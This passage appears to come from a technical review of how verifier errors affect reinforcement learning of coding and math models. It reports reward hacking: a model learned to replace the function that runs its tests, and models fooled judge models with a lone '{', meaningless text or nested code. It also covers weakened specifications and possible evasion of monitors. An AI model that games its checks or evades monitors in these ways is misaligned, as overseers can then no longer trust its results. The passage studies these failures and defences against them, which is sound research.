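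These corrections assume that a verifier is equally likely to reject any correct answer. Real errors usually follow a pattern that a model can learn and that a single error rate doesn't capture. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

### Measuring both error rates

As Moya and colleagues argue, measuring a verifier's errors requires separate labels of which candidates are correct. A few hundred are enough for a rough estimate:

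1. Draw one random sample from the accepted candidates and another from the rejected ones. Avoid labelling many attempts at the same task, because their errors tend to be alike.
2. Run every check on both samples, without stopping at the first rejection, and save the scores and vote counts. The same labels can then test any threshold.
3. Label each candidate without looking at the checks' verdicts. Use execution where it can settle the question, such as an input on which a patch contradicts the issue. Otherwise have two people judge the candidate, and record unclear cases separately.
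4. Calculate both error rates, with intervals.

The last step is easy to get wrong. Suppose the three independent checks from earlier process 10,000 candidates, accepting 6,194 and rejecting 3,806. The developer labels 300 from each group and finds that 9 of the accepted candidates (3%) are wrong and 79 of the rejected ones (26%) are correct. Neither percentage is one of Ray's error rates, which are shares of all wrong and all correct candidates. To calculate those, let A and R be the numbers accepted and rejected, p the wrong share of the accepted sample and s the correct share of the rejected sample:

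false-acceptance rate = A·p / (A·p + R·(1 − s))

false-rejection rate = R·s / (R·s + A·(1 − p))

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong share of accepted candidates, p | 3.0% | 1.6% to 5.6% |
| Correct share of rejected candidates, s | 26.3% | 21.7% to 31.6% |
| False-acceptance rate | 6.2% | 3.2% to 11.8% |
| False-rejection rate | 14.3% | 11.9% to 17.1% |

The intervals for p and s use Wilson's method, which works well for small percentages. Putting both lower limits into the formulas, and then both upper limits, gives ranges for the error rates that are somewhat wider than true 95% intervals. The false-acceptance rate is the less certain of the two because it depends on only nine wrong candidates, so extra labelling should go to the accepted group.

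Even if all 300 accepted candidates had been correct, the true error rate among accepted candidates could still be as high as about 1%. Ray adds that a measured rate of zero applies only to the cases in the test.

Intervals also don't account for disagreement about the labels. Rajan's estimate that 6.9% of the SWE-smith patches were wrong fixes has an interval of 5.4% to 8.7%. Adding a second reviewing model's labels moved the estimate by about as much, so a developer should report the uncertainty from both sampling and labeling. The audit did not sample rejected patches, so it can't provide a false-rejection rate.

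A developer who uses the labels to choose a threshold should measure the error rates on a separate set of labels, or they will look better than they are. The developer also needs to measure them again as the model changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, and they recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

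## Training a model against the checks

Training a model against a check changes the candidates the model produces, which can change the check's error rates. How much the error rates change depends partly on where in training the developer puts the check.

### Filtering once, filtering every round and rewarding directly

If a developer uses a check to filter a fixed dataset once, and 3% of the programs it accepts are wrong, then 3% of the programs in the training data are wrong. The model that wrote the programs wasn't trained on the check's verdicts, so it couldn't adapt to them.

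Filtering in every round, as AlphaVerus does, lets a trick multiply unless the check catches enough of it. For a given trick, let t be the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt that uses it, and c the share of those accepted attempts that the check catches. Let h be the chance that the verifier accepts a genuine attempt, and b the share of correct candidates that the check rejects. If the model imitates each accepted set exactly, every round multiplies the ratio of tricks to genuine attempts by

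g = t(1 − c) / (h(1 − b))

The trick dies out only if g is below 1. In the earlier example of a self-improving loop, 1% of attempts used a trick that always passed the verifier, and 10% of genuine attempts passed. The table shows the share of tricks in the accepted set after adding a check that rejects 5% of correct candidates.

| Tricks the check catches | g | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
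|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.1 | 2.1% | 29% | 95% |
| 90% | 1.05 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 95% | 0.53 | 0.5% | 0.04% | Almost none |

The check that catches 80% of tricks looks nearly as good as the others after one round of training, but has failed completely after ten. On harder tasks, where only 1% of genuine attempts pass, a check would have to catch more than 99% of tricks to stop them from spreading.

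In reinforcement learning, the developer can include the check in the reward. The model then makes new attempts at every step, and over hundreds of steps it can move towards outputs that no earlier dataset contained and on which nobody has tested the check.

### An experiment with loose tests

Rajan's audit found many tasks whose tests accept wrong patches. To find out whether such tests harm a model, Rajan proposed training on the same tasks with loose tests and with better ones, then comparing the results. Zhang (2026) ran a version of this experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*.

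The training tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A companion project, MBPP+, supplies about 105 further tests per exercise. Zhang used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 exercises, for 400 steps and with five random seeds. Programs earned the reward by passing the original tests in one arm and the extra tests in the other. Zhang scored the models from both arms with extra tests on 292 exercises that neither arm had used in training.

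Before the main runs, Zhang set a margin of 1.5 percentage points. If the experiment could rule out a loss that large, the loose tests would count as harmless on average.

The models trained on the original tests finished 0.20 points behind, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind. This rules out a loss of 1.5 points, but it doesn't show that the loss was zero, because with five seeds the experiment could not reliably detect gaps between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

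The margin is also wide for such a short run. Training raised scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP exercises and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on those from an extended version of HumanEval. The experiment can only just rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be roughly a third of the average gain.

The loose tests did reward wrong programs. About 15% of the programs that earned a reward failed the extra tests. Zhang audited all 2,821 of these failures and classed 48% as wrong programs. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test, an invalid input or a time limit. Under the first version of the audit's rules, the share classed as wrong was 69%. It fell as Zhang identified more failures with these other causes, so the figure depends heavily on the rules.

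Wrong programs did not become more common during training. Zhang again found no increase in an 800-step follow-up with two other small models, though for one of them the test would probably have missed a rise of about four points.

GRPO's method of comparing answers explains part of this. When a right program and a wrong one both pass, they earn the same reward, so GRPO doesn't favour the wrong one. In 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was wrong, so only wrong programs were rewarded. Training also seems to have selected errors that the models already made, since on 9 of 11 persistent errors, the wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false acceptances as among the trained models'.

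The average could hide damage on particular tasks. On held-out exercises with loose original tests, the models trained on those tests were 1.6 points behind, compared with 0.03 points on the other exercises. But Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, and the difference was reversed in a second model.

The most useful result for developers may be that it was easy to predict which exercises would produce wrong rewards. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each exercise from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of wrongly rewarded programs during training. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst exercises would have removed about half of the wrong rewards.

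The experiment covers small models, short tasks and one family of benchmarks. It is reported in a single-author preprint, and Zhang discloses that language models ran the training, wrote the analysis code and drafted the text. Other persistent errors can do much more damage. In arithmetic experiments that Zhang cites, Egashira and colleagues (2026) planted systematic false acceptances in a verifier, and training levelled off early or collapsed, depending on the pattern of errors.

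### When a model learns to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a more serious harm. A model that learned reward hacking in coding environments used to train real products also became misaligned in its behaviour beyond the tests.

This result and Zhang's are compatible because the models learned different things. The errors in MBPP were specific to particular tests. A wrong program that passes three weak tests for one exercise doesn't help with the next, so the model had no general trick to learn.

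Replacing the function that runs the tests, by contrast, works on every task. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, learned to do this when trained on LeetCode programming problems in an environment that allowed it. The model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers before training, and hacked in 79% afterwards. It learned this within about 100 steps, a quarter of the length of Zhang's main runs, so a short training run alone doesn't explain why Zhang saw no growth.

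Whether a behaviour counts as cheating may also affect whether learning it leads to wider misalignment. A wrong MBPP program usually looks like an honest attempt with a mistake in it, while a model that disables its tests is cheating. Zhang suggests that this is why the MBPP errors might not lead to wider misalignment, but did not test the idea. MacDiarmid and colleagues' work on inoculation prompting gives it some support. When the training instructions presented the hack as acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but the wider misalignment fell.

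The two studies also measured different outcomes. Zhang tested coding ability, so a change in the model's behaviour elsewhere would not have affected the result. A small loss of coding ability therefore doesn't show that a loose verifier is safe.

Verified programs can contain both kinds of error. `assume(false)` is a general trick, which is why it could spread so quickly through AlphaVerus. When a developer supplies the specifications, each weak one has its own gap, more like a loose MBPP test. But when the model also writes the specification, it can choose an easy postcondition for any task, so weakening the specification becomes a general trick. A developer with limited time should probably start by closing the gaps that work on every task.

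### When the judge becomes the target

A judge model can become less accurate when another model trains against it. Huang and colleagues saw this happen with a 1.5-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned to judge mathematical answers. On a fixed set of answers that rules had failed to accept, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the judge recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%.

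They then used the judge and the rules together to reward Qwen2.5-7B during reinforcement learning. At each checkpoint, they also had the model answer 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers. GPT-4o's grades played no part in training, so the researchers could use them to check whether the reward was still accurate.

For about 450 steps, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades. The training reward then jumped, and GPT-4o's grades later fell steeply. The model had learned to answer with a single character such as `{`, or with long strings of meaningless text, and the judge marked these answers correct. The model's best average benchmark score was 55.6, compared with 55.0 when training with rules alone and 57.3 when training with the same judge without fine-tuning.

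The untrained judge's reward stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout, but the judge could still be fooled. Huang and colleagues also gave various judges fake answers to 471 questions. When the fake answer was just an empty symbol, the untrained judge accepted it 23.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned judge. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to discover this flaw. A stronger model might, so a training run in which one model doesn't exploit the judge is only limited evidence that the next model won't.

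A third judge, xVerify, gives its verdict without writing its reasoning first. It accepted 0.2% of the empty symbols, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's during training. A misleading answer has more text to influence when a judge writes its reasoning, which may explain the difference. However, xVerify was also larger and was trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

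How much damage a fooled judge can do also depends on its place in the pipeline. Huang and colleagues' judge reviewed answers that the rules had rejected, so fooling it was enough to earn a reward. A judge in a critique stage sees only candidates that the verifier has accepted, and it can only reject them. Meaningless text won't get that far, because it won't compile in Dafny or Lean. Even if the model learns to fool this judge every time, the only bad candidates rewarded will be those that the verifier wrongly accepted.

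An exploit model should be harder to fool with words, because the verifier has to confirm each exploit. But a model trained against it could still learn to write weak specifications whose exploits are hard to prove, like the sorting specification that accepted [1, 2, 2] for the input [1, 1, 2].

A similar failure occurred outside mathematics. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated phone apps for tasks such as searching a calendar. Its verifier requires exact matches for details such as an email's identifier and uses a language model to judge free text. An agent trained against an early version of the verifier learned to fill its final message with increasingly complex code. In one case, the agent said it would name the user's most frequent contact but wrote only nested conditions, and the judge accepted the message.

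Froger and colleagues added a task-independent check on the style of the message and saw no further hacking in later experiments. They don't report how often the agent had used the trick or how many good messages the new check rejected. On 450 human-labelled trajectories, 99% of the verifier's acceptances were correct. But those trajectories came from running various models on the benchmark, so the figure doesn't measure how the verifier performs against an agent trained to pass it.

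Both hacks used text that no genuine answer would contain. A simple rule, such as a length limit or a required format checked before the judge reads the answer, could have blocked much of it. Such rules won't stop a wrong answer that looks normal, so the developer also needs a separate grader, as Huang and colleagues had, to detect when the reward stops being accurate.

### Discarding or penalising a flagged attempt

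When a check flags an attempt during reinforcement learning, the developer can leave it out of the update, give it no reward or give it a negative reward. The choice affects what the model learns from the whole group of attempts. For example, a GRPO group might contain two correct answers, two hacks that pass the tests and four failures, and the check might flag only the hacks. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0. The table gives the advantage of each kind of answer.

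| Response to the hacks | Correct answer | Hack | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Leave them out | +1.41 | No effect | −0.71 |
| Reward of 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Reward of −1 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0.00 |

Leaving the hacks out of training stops the model from learning them directly, but doesn't discourage them. A reward of 0 discourages them as much as ordinary failures, and a reward of −1 discourages them more. Each option has the same effect on correct answers that the check flags by mistake.

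The environment where Qwen3-4B learned to replace the test function allows a direct comparison between penalizing hacks and leaving them out of the training update. With a monitor that identified every hack, a penalty as large as the reward for a correct answer kept hacking near 0%, while leaving hacks out let it reach 0.9%. The monitor flagged an answer only if its code was wrong, so the model could still earn a reward when it solved the problem and also replaced the test function. The model did this more often when hacks were left out, which probably made real hacks more likely.

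Penalizing flagged attempts also worked better than removing them when the monitor made mistakes. One monitor, a judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5, was right only about half the time during training, although it flagged roughly 85% to 95% of hacks. Penalizing the attempts it flagged still gave some protection, but when those attempts were only removed, the model learned to hack in two of three runs.

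Training against the monitor also lowered coding performance, because an inaccurate monitor penalised good code too. With equally accurate monitors, penalties reduced performance by about 2% more than leaving attempts out did. Each setting had only three runs, and most runs either avoided hacking or began hacking at a high rate, so more runs could change the comparison.

Filtering can fail if the monitor removes too many good attempts, because the few hacks it misses then have a larger influence on the update. A penalty can fail if it is too small or the monitor misses too many hacks. The average hack can then still earn more reward than the average attempt, and training will reinforce hacking.

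The model may also have learned to evade the monitors. In the runs where it learned to hack despite a judge or another imperfect monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. In one of them, the answers grew unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. There were too few of these runs to prove that the model had learned to avoid detection.

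### How one developer combines the checks

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current production system that uses many of these checks. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, and its reinforcement learning produced over 100 million attempts in four weeks. At that scale, a hack that occurs once in a million attempts would appear about 100 times.

Much of the checking happens before training. Reflection AI started with several million tasks and kept nearly one million. For repair tasks taken from real repositories, the tests had to fail on the old code and pass on the reference fix. Models then judged whether the description covered everything the tests required and whether a trivial or incomplete solution could pass. A model answered each question three times, and a single negative judgement removed the task.

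An agent also wrote down the requirements before it saw the hidden tests, then tried to build wrong solutions that would pass them. Such a solution counted only if it relied solely on information that the model in training would have. For command-line tasks, another agent received a list of known hacks and attacked the verifier. Reflection AI removed every task that this agent hacked.

Reflection AI ran the tests in a separate environment during training on software tasks. If a submission passed, a judge examined the code and the verifier for evidence of reward hacking, and the submission received zero reward if the judge classified it as a successful hack. Reflection AI also looked for suspicious solutions and for nearly identical patches with different grades, and removed tasks after finding new hacks in training runs.

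A judge is safer to use when it can take a reward away but can't grant one to a submission that fails the tests. However, a correct submission that the judge misclassifies gets the same reward as a failure.

Reflection AI's account of this training does not include the judge's error rate, the number of submissions that received zero, or a comparison with a run without the judge. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the judge contributed beyond the earlier filters or how many good solutions it penalized. Testing the finished model for reward hacking would not answer these questions by itself, because the result would reflect the combined effect of all the checks. A developer who adopts this design could measure the judge's accuracy by sampling passing submissions throughout training, both accepted and zeroed, and labelling them with a method that is not used in the reward.
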